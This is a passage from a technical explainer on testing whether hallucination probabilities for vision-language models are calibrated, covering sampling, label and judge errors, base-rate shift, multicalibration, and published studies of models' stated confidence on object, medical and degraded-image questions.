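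Bootstrap intervals can account for questions that share an image by resampling images instead of questions, so that each time an image is drawn, all of its questions enter the sample. CAWCR's *Confidence intervals for verification scores*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, recommends the same approach for weather data that are related in space or time. Resampling images works well for the Brier score, paired differences, and the calibration slope and intercept. Consistency resampling is harder to adapt because it draws each label separately. A simple check is to repeat the test with one randomly chosen question per image, though this discards much of the data.

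### Recalibration needs separate answers

If a developer replaces each of the five predictions with the observed rate in its bin, the ECE on the same 200 answers becomes zero. This zero does not measure calibration on new answers, because the adjusted predictions also fit the chance variation in the sample.

The recalibrated predictions have a Brier score of 0.154 on the answers used to fit them, compared with 0.1635 for the original predictions. Chance errors in the five fitted rates make this score about 0.005 better than the true rates would score on the same answers, and would make the score on new answers about 0.005 worse. The expected score on new answers is therefore about 0.164, which is no better than the original score. Correcting only the slope and intercept would overfit less, because it estimates two numbers instead of five.

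With a few hundred answers, cross-validation makes better use of the labels than a single split. The developer can split the data into five parts, as Berta and colleagues do for V-ECE, and for each part apply a correction fitted on the other four. All the questions about an image must stay in the same part. If the developer tries several recalibration methods, they must also choose the best one without using the answers in the final test.

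### Planning the sample

The number of answers needed in a bin depends on the hallucination rate r and the acceptable margin of error w:

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r)/w².

For a rate of 10% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives about 138 answers. A margin of 3 points would require 384. These counts are for a single bin. In the example, 30% of the answers have a prediction of 0.10, so getting 138 answers in that bin would take about 460 in total. If only 5% of the answers fell in the bin, the total would be nearly 2,800.

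When hallucinations are rare, a small sample may contain none. If 60 answers contain no hallucinations, the true rate could still be nearly 5%, because at that rate the chance of finding none is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after finding none in n answers is 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 answers with no hallucinations.

Estimating the example's calibration slope to within 0.1 would take about 1,900 answers. Detecting the 0.003 difference between the two detectors' Brier scores, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 460. All of these figures assume independent answers, so they have to be multiplied by the factor for repeated images.

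If labels are expensive, the developer can label a larger share of the answers with high predictions, which are usually scarce. The hallucination rate within each bin remains valid if the developer chooses answers at random from that bin. To compute the overall ECE and Brier score, the developer then has to weight each bin by its share of the original answers.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is a table of each bin's number of answers, mean prediction and number of hallucinations. Readers can recompute the ECE, the ECE expected by chance and the interval for each bin from it. Publishing the individual predictions and labels, with an identifier for each image, also lets readers try other bins and account for repeated images.

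A report should also state what was labelled (e.g. whole answers or single claims), where the probability came from, how the bins were chosen, and how many responses were left out and why. If the predictions were recalibrated, the report should identify the answers used to fit the recalibration.

Suppose that each of the 200 answers in the example was about a different photograph. The main results could then be reported as follows:

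"Annotators labelled 41 of 200 answers as hallucinated. With one bin for each of the detector's five predicted values, the ECE was 0.09, compared with 0.04 expected by chance if the detector were perfectly calibrated (p = 0.002, consistency resampling). The Brier score was 0.164 (standard error 0.020), and always predicting the base rate would have scored 0.163. Of the 80 answers with a predicted probability of 0.05, 12 were hallucinated (15%, 95% interval 9% to 24%). Too few answers had predictions of 0.40 or 0.70 to tell whether those predictions were calibrated."

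## How do the labels and the choice of questions change the result?

The calculations so far assume that the annotators' labels are correct and that the 200 answers are typical of what the model will produce in use. If either assumption is wrong, a calibrated detector can look miscalibrated, or the reverse. A larger sample collected and labeled the same way would have the same problem.

### Wrong answers that contain no hallucination

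An answer can be wrong without containing a hallucination, for example because the model refused, misread the question or reasoned incorrectly. A plot of confidence against accuracy counts these answers as wrong, so it does not show the hallucination rate.

Suppose 16 of the example's 159 answers without hallucinations are wrong for reasons like these, and all 41 hallucinated answers also count as wrong.

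| Predicted probability | Answers | Hallucinated | Wrong for any reason | Hallucination rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 12 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 9 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 9 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The ECE is 0.13 when predictions are measured against errors, compared with 0.09 against hallucinations. The corrections based on the curve also differ. Predictions of 0.40 are too high for hallucinations but too low for errors, and predictions of 0.70 look perfect against errors. A developer who recalibrated on errors would raise the predictions of 0.40, even though they are already too high for hallucinations.

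*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that mix hallucinations with other errors. Eight models answered 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, and GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer to decide whether it contained a hallucination. The questions include 558 from MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, where a wrong answer may be an arithmetic mistake. GPT-4 was given the question and both answers but not the image, so it could not check any detail missing from the reference answer.

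*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä et al., 2026) classifies SHEEP as a dataset of descriptive errors, not errors in visual reasoning. A detector calibrated on HALP's labels could therefore be miscalibrated on SHEEP's, even if its predictions stayed the same.

### One claim or a whole answer

Small chances of hallucination in single claims add up over a whole answer, such as a caption that names several objects. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 3% chance of being hallucinated, the answer has a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination.

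The 26% holds only if the claims are independent. The chance of at least one hallucination is 3% if a model that gets one claim wrong gets all ten wrong, and 30% if no answer ever contains two hallucinations. In practice, hallucinations cluster. Ehsan and colleagues found that the worst tenth of SHEEP's responses held more than half of the characters marked as errors. Calibrated probabilities for single claims are therefore not enough to work out a calibrated probability for the whole answer, so answer-level probabilities need their own test.

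Clustering also limits how much information the extra labels add. Splitting 200 answers into ten claims each gives 2,000 labels, but with a correlation of 0.3 within answers, these are equivalent to only about 540 independent claims under the formula for several questions about one image.

Counting errors per caption instead of per object can even reverse a comparison between models. In the short captions that Li and colleagues tested, 10.5% of the objects LLaVA mentioned were absent from the image, slightly better than MultiModal-GPT's 11.1%. But LLaVA's captions were more than five times as long, and 32.7% of them mentioned at least one absent object, compared with 15.0% of MultiModal-GPT's.

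Asking LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption" made its output about 40% longer, and the share of outputs that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Hallucination probabilities calibrated on the short captions would probably have been much too low for the descriptions.

### Errors in the labels

Researchers often use another model as the judge to save on labelling. If r is the true hallucination rate, m the share of hallucinations the judge misses and f the share of sound answers it wrongly flags, then

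reported rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f.

A judge that misses 10% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers would overstate a true hallucination rate of 5%. It would flag 4.5% + 4.75% = 9.25% of answers, and more than half of those flags would be false alarms. A perfectly calibrated predictor that assigns each answer a 0.05 probability of hallucination would then appear to be off by about 4 percentage points.

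With this judge, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. The curve of a perfect predictor therefore looks too flat, as if the predictions were too extreme. If the example's five predictions were exactly right, the judge's labels would give rates of 0.09, 0.14, 0.22, 0.39 and 0.65, and so an ECE of 0.034 even without chance error. A larger sample would not reduce this error from the judge.

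Someone who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

r = (reported rate − f)/(1 − m − f).

If this judge had flagged 12 of the 80 answers whose predicted probability was 0.05, the corrected rate would be (0.15 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 0.12, which is still more than twice the prediction. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same at every predicted probability. This is doubtful if the judge and the detector are similar models, because they may misjudge the same answers. Their shared mistakes would make the detector look better calibrated than it is.

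When hallucinations are rare, having people check only the answers the judge flagged removes most of the error in the reported rate. At a true rate of 5%, they would check about 93 answers in 1,000. Removing the false alarms would lower the reported rate from 9.25% to 4.5%, and the remaining error would come only from hallucinations the judge missed.

Kogilathota and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, on 200 examples. Three expert annotators labelled the examples independently and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4 matched their consensus in 97% of cases, disagreeing on about 6. The 95% Wilson interval for the disagreement rate is 1.4% to 6.4%.

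That is a good result, but its effect on calibration depends on whether the judge's errors were false alarms or misses. Across the eight models, between 6% and 13% of answers were hallucinated, depending on the type of question. Suppose 20 of the 200 examples were hallucinated. If all 6 disagreements were false alarms, the judge flagged 3.3% of sound answers, and answers with a true hallucination rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of about 5%. If all 6 were misses, the judge missed 30% of hallucinations. A judge that never flagged anything would still have matched the annotators 90% of the time, so the four counts (hallucinated or sound, flagged or not) are much more useful than the percentage of agreement.

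Other judges have done far worse on harder tasks. Mickus and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B label responses in SHEEP as one of five types of hallucination or as no hallucination. A label counted as correct if it matched any one of the three annotators' labels, but accuracy on model-written responses was still only 40% to 68%, depending on the language and the model that wrote them. These figures are not directly comparable with HALP's 97%, because choosing among six labels is harder than making a yes/no decision and the responses were open-ended.

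### RePOPE: corrected labels for a standard test

Human labels contain errors too. POPE takes its answer key from the object labels in MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the objects in all 500 POPE images by consensus.

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
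| Object absent | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most objects wrongly listed as present resembled something in the picture, such as a motorcycle listed where there was a scooter. The objects wrongly listed as absent were easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass. The ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

The label errors make models look more reliable than they are. When a model answers "yes" about an absent object that the original label wrongly lists as present, the hallucination counts as a correct answer. On the questions with randomly chosen absent objects, 4.1% of the "yes" answers from InternVL2.5-26B were hallucinations according to the original labels and 8.8% according to the corrected ones. For Ovis2-4B, the figure rose from 1.8% to 4.2%. A detector that gave InternVL's "yes" answers an average hallucination probability of 0.04 would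 have looked well calibrated on the original labels, although the rate under the corrected labels was more than twice as high.

The corrections also changed the ranking of models. In Neuhaus and Hein's results, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 on POPE's main accuracy measure, the F1 score, averaged over the three sets of questions.

RePOPE leaves out the ambiguous questions, which makes the labels cleaner but also removes cases where a probability near 0.5 might have been the most sensible prediction. Papers that report POPE results may also use different labels. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026), for instance, uses the corrected labels for the MSCOCO questions, but POPE also has questions on two other image collections that RePOPE does not cover.

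### When annotators disagree

Free text may have no single correct label. Ehsan and colleagues found that 80% to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated in SHEEP were marked by only one of the three annotators. Requiring two votes would discard these marks and lower the hallucination rate per character by a factor of five to seven.

Combining annotations also greatly increases the share of responses with at least one marked span. Mickus and colleagues report that most single annotations of model-written responses contain no marked spans. When the annotations are combined, Athar, Ahsan and Jung (2026), in *SKstars at SHROOM*, count at least one marked span in 74.7% of the English training responses. If three annotators each independently marked 37% of responses, about 75% of responses would have at least one mark (1 − 0.63³ ≈ 0.75).

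Annotators disagreed partly because the boundary of what counts as a hallucination is unclear. Ehsan and colleagues describe cases where annotators marked a photograph's location as a hallucination because nothing in the image displayed it, even though the model had inferred it correctly. Annotators were also inconsistent about whether to mark correct details that accompanied a wrong description. Agreement also varied with how items were selected. It was lowest on randomly sampled model outputs, which are closest to ordinary use, and highest on mistakes that people had written deliberately.

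The labelling rule can change a prediction's score. Suppose one of three annotators marks a claim as a hallucination, and the detector gives the claim a hallucination probability of 1/3.

| Treatment of the three votes | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any vote counts | 1 | 0.44 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 0.11 |
| Share of votes | 1/3 | 0 |
| Each vote scored separately, then averaged | 1, 0, 0 | 0.22 |

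SHROOM-Visions uses the share of votes as the target. Vázquez and colleagues derive a probability for each character from the annotators' marks, which preserves the disagreement between annotators. A prediction of 0.33 is then right if about a third of annotators would mark the claim, so calibration depends on the annotators as well as the image.

### From the test set to real use

Models often hallucinate more on test sets than in ordinary use, because researchers choose questions that provoke hallucinations. SHEEP draws its questions from HaloQuest and VISaGE. HaloQuest includes false premises and visually difficult images, and VISaGE has photographs of unusual objects such as three-legged cats. In the SHROOM-Visions test data, 74.5% to 84.5% of the items contained at least one marked hallucination, depending on the language.

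Suppose a test set of 1,000 answers contains 400 hallucinations, and a detector gives a probability of 0.50 to 60 hallucinated answers and 60 sound ones. That prediction is calibrated, because half of the 120 answers are hallucinated. Now suppose that 1,000 answers in real use contain only 100 hallucinations, and that the detector still gives 0.50 to 15% of hallucinated answers and 10% of sound ones. It then gives 0.50 to 15 hallucinated answers and 90 sound ones, so the true hallucination rate among them is 15/105, or 0.14.

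In general, if the base rate changes from h to h′, the odds of a hallucination change by a constant factor:

new odds = old odds × [h′/(1 − h′)] / [h/(1 − h)].

When the share of hallucinated answers falls from 40% to 10%, the odds that an answer is hallucinated are divided by 6. The table shows what calibrated predictions from three test sets should become when 10% of answers are hallucinated.

| Prediction | Test set with 40% hallucinated | Test set with 50% hallucinated | Test set with 80% hallucinated |
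|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Under the same assumption, the AUROC does not change, so it gives no warning that the probabilities are no longer calibrated.

The share of "yes" answers that are hallucinated depends on how many questions ask about absent objects, and balanced test sets such as POPE fix that proportion at half. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" for 99.2% of present objects and 6.9% of randomly chosen absent ones. At those rates, 6.5% of its "yes" answers are hallucinations if half the objects people ask about are absent, 0.8% if a tenth are, and 38% if nine tenths are. AMBER's existence questions ask only about absent objects, so every "yes" is a hallucination and any predicted probability of hallucination below 1 is too low.

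The odds formula fails if the questions also become harder or easier. POPE's random and adversarial versions differ only in the absent objects they ask about, which are harder to rule out in the adversarial version. On the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered "yes" to 4% of questions about absent objects in the random version and 24% in the adversarial version. The share of absent objects was the same in both, so the formula would have made no correction.

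Labeling a random sample of answers from real use is safer. The formula shifts the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount, which is the same as changing the calibration intercept. A developer can estimate the intercept from a few hundred answers, then check whether the predictions still need other corrections.

### Groups with opposite errors

A detector's predictions can match the overall hallucination rate in a sample and still be far off for particular kinds of question. Suppose a detector assigns a 0.20 probability of hallucination to each of 100 answers about objects and 100 answers about text in images. If 5 of the object answers and 35 of the text answers are hallucinated, the overall rate is 40/200 = 0.20 and the ECE is zero, but the prediction is off by 15 percentage points in each group.

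Finer bins reveal errors that cancel when a bin mixes different predictions, but here every prediction is the same, so the groups have to be examined separately. The miscalibration is easy to detect in this example. A calibrated detector would have about 20 hallucinations in each group, with a standard deviation of 4, so chance is very unlikely to produce counts of 5 and 35.

Hallucination rates can differ widely between types of question. HALP reports an average rate of about 11%, but the rate was 47% for questions about time and video and 7% for questions about text in images. A detector that gave every answer a hallucination probability of 0.11 would be calibrated over the whole set, but that probability would be far too low for questions about time and video.

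*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example of overconfidence and underconfidence cancelling out, using the text model Qwen3-8B. Among answers about computer security that a predictor had given 70% to 80% confidence, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, a gap of only 1.4 percentage points. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it had not, while mean confidence was about 76% in both groups. The average gap across the two groups, weighted by group size, was therefore about 19 points.

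*Multicalibration* requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection:

P(hallucinated | predicted probability = p, answer in group g) = p.

An answer can belong to several groups, for instance if it is both in French and about counting. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) formed groups for text models by clustering similar prompts and by asking the model yes/no questions about each prompt. For every combination of a group and a predicted value, the basic algorithm computes the squared gap between the prediction and the observed rate, weighted by the combination's share of the answers. It replaces the prediction with the observed rate where this weighted gap is largest, and repeats the process until all the groups are within a set tolerance.

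Fedorova and colleagues compared groups based only on topic with a set that also included groups based on features of the model's reasoning. The added groups lowered the Brier score on new answers by 4.5% to 15.0% across four text benchmarks. Calibration within topics stayed about the same, so most of the gain probably came from better separation of right and wrong answers.

Correcting predictions separately for each group leaves fewer answers for each correction. With five predicted values and four groups, 200 answers leave an average of 10 for each combination. At a true rate of 0.20, the observed rate among 10 answers has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so many of the corrections would mostly fit random variation. Detommaso and colleagues note this overfitting and reduce it by pooling all the answers in a group that have predictions below or above a given value.

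Even the formal definition is looser for small groups. It limits a group's mean squared gap to α, the chosen tolerance, divided by the group's share of all answers. If α is 0.001, the typical gap can be up to 4.5 percentage points in a group with half of the answers, and up to 14 points in a group with a twentieth of them. Small groups, such as questions about medicine labels, may be the ones that most need protection.

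With a few hundred answers, a more realistic requirement is only that the average prediction in each group match the group's hallucination rate. Detommaso and colleagues describe a regression that does this with one adjustment per group, so four groups need four estimates instead of twenty. Predictions that are too high can still offset ones that are too low within a group, but the method would correct the average predictions for the two groups of 100 answers above. The developer should fix the groups, like the score and the bins, before seeing the labels.

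### Answers with no readable confidence

When a model is asked to state its confidence as a number, some responses contain no usable number. The model may refuse, reach its output limit first, or write a phrase such as "fairly sure" instead. Researchers often drop these responses, which lowers the hallucination rate in the sample if the dropped responses are more likely to be hallucinated than the rest.

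Suppose that 20 of the 200 answers have no readable confidence, and 12 of these 20 are hallucinated. The remaining 180 answers contain 29 hallucinations, a rate of 16%. If the 20 are left out, a model with a mean hallucination probability of 0.16 would seem to have the right average, although its users would see hallucinations in 20.5% of all 200 answers. Such omissions may explain the suspiciously low ECE for Qwen3-8B in Ni and colleagues' study.

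Refusals need a separate rule. A refusal that makes no claim about the image contains no hallucination, so counting refusals as sound answers gives a lower hallucination rate than excluding them. Either choice is acceptable, but two models that refuse at different rates can be compared only if both are scored under the same rule.

The possible effect of the missing predictions on the Brier score is easy to calculate. Suppose the 180 readable answers have a score of 0.130. The score for all 200 would be 0.117 if the other 20 predictions were perfect and 0.217 if they were as bad as possible. A developer can also choose a substitute value in advance, such as 0.20 for every missing prediction. The 12 hallucinated answers among the 20 would then add 0.64 each to the sum of squared errors and the 8 sound ones 0.04 each, for an overall score of 0.157. If the system will show users a default warning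 when the confidence is missing, the probability behind that warning is the natural substitute.

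## Does a multimodal model's stated confidence track its hallucinations?

In most models tested, stated confidence tracks hallucinations only weakly. The models state high confidence in nearly every answer, right or wrong. Training can bring their average confidence close to their accuracy, but the match may not hold for other kinds of questions or for poor images.

Most of the evidence concerns wrong answers in general, because few studies label hallucinations separately. It also comes mainly from open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the leading commercial models of 2026.

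### Questions about objects

POPE and AMBER are the most direct tests, since many of their questions are about things that are not in the image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, tested four open models on both. They showed each model a question with an answer and asked how certain it was, from 1% to 100%, that the answer was right. The prompt attributed the answer to "a language model", because models gave inflated ratings when asked about their own answers.

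The table shows the ECE before and after training that was meant to improve the stated confidence.

| | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial | AMBER, attributes | AMBER, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.57 → 0.42 | 0.55 → 0.44 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.41 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.39 | 0.47 → 0.40 | 0.44 → 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.40 → 0.29 | 0.34 → 0.33 |
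| InternVL2-8B | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.25 → 0.22 | 0.31 → 0.29 |

Zhao and colleagues do not give the number of questions or bins. Chance can't explain the largest values, though, because a calibrated model would have an ECE of at most about 0.18 even with only 50 questions and ten bins.

Qwen-VL-Chat seems to have stated nearly the same confidence every time. On AMBER's attribute questions, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.473. A model that stated 97% for every answer and was right half the time would get about 0.47 on both.

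Zhao and colleagues added noise to the part of the image that showed the object, and trained the model to state a lower confidence the more noise there was. With half the maximum noise, the model should state 50%. But this target measures how visible the object is, and a model might recognise a half-obscured dog nearly every time. That may be why the training improved the ranking of answers much more than the calibration. On the adversarial POPE questions, Qwen2-VL gave its highest confidence to the right answer in 4% of cases before training and 72% after, while its ECE only fell from 0.48 to 0.39. (The 4% is far below guessing on yes/no questions, perhaps because the model often gave both answers the same confidence and ties counted as wrong.) After training, Qwen-VL-Chat's Brier score on the attribute questions was 0.278, still worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%.

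Zhao and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probability. Before training, the rank correlation between the two on POPE was 0.70 to 0.78 for InternVL2 but only 0.06 to 0.11 for Qwen-VL-Chat, so in some models they are almost unrelated.

Even these results don't isolate hallucinations, because the ECE pools wrong "yes" answers on POPE with wrong "no" answers, which only overlook an object.

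### Medical images

The studies of medical questions measured only accuracy, so the errors they count may also come from too little medical knowledge.

In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues asked four models 1,179 closed questions, such as whether a picture contains the liver, and requested a confidence score with each answer. They then tried to correct the scores by warning the model that it would be punished for confident mistakes and telling it that its answer seemed wrong. They passed its reply to a text model, which set a new confidence score without seeing the image.

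| | ECE | AUROC | ECE after interrogation | AUROC after interrogation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.443 | 0.495 | 0.262 | 0.551 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.327 | 0.564 | 0.181 | 0.570 |
| Molmo | 0.277 | 0.519 | 0.198 | 0.553 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.256 | 0.496 | 0.145 | 0.593 |

Before the interrogation, the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was near chance for all four models. When the researchers instead asked LLaVA-Med for several guesses with a probability for each, the AUROC was exactly 0.5 on all three source datasets, the value it would have if the model gave the same top probability every time.

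The interrogation lowered the ECE by about 40% on average but barely improved the AUROC. Lowering every score would have had much the same effect.

LLaVA-Med, which had extra training on medical data, was the most overconfident of the four models. Du and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may harm calibration. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways.

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) asked whether larger models are better calibrated. They tested eight models from three families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and had a language model judge the answers. For their main comparison, they sampled 20 answers to each question and used the agreement among them as the measure of confidence.

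| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.605 | 0.943 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.651 | 0.954 | 0.307 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.227 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.285 |

Size made no consistent difference. In every row, the ECE is within 0.02 of the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so nearly all of the error comes from overconfidence.

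Stated confidence was no better. Averaged over the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, its ECE was 0.243 on closed questions and 0.419 on open ones, where the model had to answer in its own words. Most changes to the prompt did not help, but Platt scaling, which adjusts the calibration slope and intercept, cut the ECE to 0.038 and 0.042 in five-fold cross-validation. With equal-count bins, the remaining error was about 0.10. Some of that is probably chance, and some may be real error that cancels out in the wider bins.

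Recalibration of this kind doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so Byun and colleagues also tried adding new information. They sampled ten answers with the original image and ten with a slightly altered copy, then calculated a hallucination score from the spread of meanings in the two sets. Combining this score with the stated confidence raised the AUROC on open questions by an average of 10 percentage points across the eight models. For InternVL3-8B, it rose from 0.614 to 0.742. The samples therefore contain evidence about errors that is not reflected in the models' stated confidence. Results on closed questions were mixed, and the AUROC for LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell slightly.

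### Separate confidence in perception and reasoning

A single confidence score cannot separate a model's uncertainty about the image from its uncertainty about its reasoning. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained models to describe the image, reason about it, and then rate their confidence in each step from 0 to 10. They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower score. For example, scores of 2 for perception and 9 for reasoning give about 3.3.

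The training used 12,000 questions and rewarded the model for correct answers and for a combined confidence with a low Brier score. The descriptions had no correctness labels, so the researchers instead rated a description as more certain if masking 80% of the image strongly changed the model's token probabilities, and if those probabilities were concentrated on few words. They checked this rating on 1,500 image descriptions by the untrained model, which Gemini 3 Pro judged for correctness. The rating separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746.

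The training lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's average ECE, computed with ten bins, from 0.421 to 0.098 on 13 sets of mostly mathematical questions. It also improved discrimination, raising the model's AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071.

The figures for the untrained models look doubtful. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so it cannot exceed 1 minus its accuracy. Xiao and colleagues describe the untrained 4B model as consistently overconfident. Yet on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, they report an accuracy of 0.514 and an ECE of 0.773, far above the limit of 0.486. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) give two average ECEs for the untrained 8B model on ten benchmarks, 0.402, which they took from Xiao and colleagues, and 0.275, which probably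 comes from their own run. The training may therefore have helped less than the published comparison suggests.

Two further tests bear more directly on hallucination. In the first, the researchers removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual maths problems. The untrained 4B model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70, although it could no longer see what the questions were about. The trained model's fell from 0.83 to 0.22.

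In the second, they labelled 1,000 answers by hand according to whether the model had read the image correctly. The untrained model stated high confidence in its perception either way, while the trained one was clearly less confident when it had misread the image. This is good evidence that training can make stated confidence respond to hallucinations. However, the researchers compared the distributions of confidence and did not report an ECE for perception, so the result does not show that the confidence is calibrated. In a separate review of the trained model's wrong answers, hallucination was the most common cause of those with a combined confidence above 0.40.

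### Confidence in dark and blurred photographs

A useful hallucination probability should rise when an image becomes hard to read. Ferdous (2026) tested this in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, a single-author preprint. The model had to pick the right dish from four options for each of 100 food photographs. Ferdous repeated the test with six kinds of image damage, such as blur, glare and low light, at three strengths each. Including the undamaged photographs, there were 19 conditions with 100 answers each.

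Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its accuracy was 0.99 on undamaged food photographs. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, accuracy fell to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but average stated confidence was still 0.87. Ferdous measured only accuracy, but a wrong dish name is close to a hallucination because the photograph does not support it. If wrong names count as hallucinations, the model's confidence on the dark, noisy photographs implied a hallucination probability of 0.13, while the actual rate was 0.78.

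The constant confidence may be partly due to the prompt, as Ferdous acknowledges. The prompt included a sample reply with the answer "pizza" and a confidence of 85, close to the value the model then stated for every item. Ferdous tried two other prompts on five items each, but neither produced a usable answer with a confidence.

When all the confidence values fall in one bin, the ECE is simply the difference between accuracy and mean confidence:

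- undamaged photographs: |0.99 − 0.90| = 0.09
- darkest photographs: |0.22 − 0.87| = 0.65

Both match the reported values. The ECE of a model that always states the same confidence depends on how hard the questions are, and it can improve as the model's accuracy falls. At 30% brightness the model made eight mistakes instead of one, but its ECE was lower than on undamaged photographs because its accuracy had moved closer to its constant stated confidence.

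| Brightness | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.103 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.039 | 0.067 |
| 15% | 0.22 | 0.650 | 0.756 |

The last column gives the results after Ferdous recalibrated the model with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence by one number, the temperature. Ferdous fitted the temperature on separate, undamaged photographs. The model was underconfident on those, stating 0.90 when it was right 99% of the time. The fitted temperature was 0.5, which doubles the log-odds and so squares the odds. A confidence of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 81 to 1, or a confidence of 0.988, close to the accuracy of 0.99.

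The same correction raised confidence on the darkest photographs from 0.87 to about 0.98, when confidence should have fallen to 0.22. It also increased the ECE in four less extreme conditions, all with accuracy of 0.93 or lower.

Ferdous explains the failure by noting that rescaling cannot add information to a nearly constant signal, although a constant can still be calibrated within one condition. Platt scaling fitted on the darkest photographs could lower the stated confidence from 0.87 to about 0.22 and remove nearly all of the ECE there. However, no single correction can suit both clear and dark photographs, because the model states almost the same confidence for both.

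Ferdous describes an earlier study that tested the stated confidence of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on damaged images. All three stayed overconfident, and their ECE rose with the damage. Models that more often declined to answer were better calibrated. Qwen2-VL could not decline to answer in Ferdous's own test, which was multiple-choice.

### Are token probabilities better?

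Ferdous mainly claims that the model's token probabilities distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but its stated confidence does not. On undamaged photographs, the answer's average token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 for this distinction, compared with 0.49 for stated confidence. The 95% bootstrap interval for the 0.92 is 0.86 to 0.97, which seems precise.

But at an accuracy of 0.99, only one of the 100 answers was wrong, so the AUROC is the share of the 99 right answers that had a higher token probability than that one mistake. If token probability were unrelated to correctness, this share would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it would be at least 0.92 about 8% of the time.

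The bootstrap interval hides this problem. About 37% of the resampled datasets do not contain the wrong answer, so their AUROC is undefined. The rest contain one or more copies of the same wrong answer. The interval therefore reflects only the variation among right answers, not how the AUROC would change if the model had made a different mistake.

Ferdous calls the difference between the two signals statistically robust in four conditions where their intervals do not overlap. Accuracy is 0.99 in all four, so each comparison depends on a single wrong answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 1.00 in two conditions with compressed photographs. Those conditions also had one wrong answer each, and Ferdous rightly warns against reading anything into the result there.

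The conditions with more mistakes are better evidence. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Condition | Wrong answers | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 (0.50–0.75) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
| Shrunk to 15% and enlarged again | 8 | 0.50 (0.30–0.70) | 0.95 (0.88–1.00) |
| Brightness 30% | 8 | 0.61 (0.43–0.79) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) |
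| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 (0.55–0.83) | 0.91 (0.80–0.98) |
| Brightness 15% | 78 | 0.68 (0.54–0.80) | 0.62 (0.48–0.75) |

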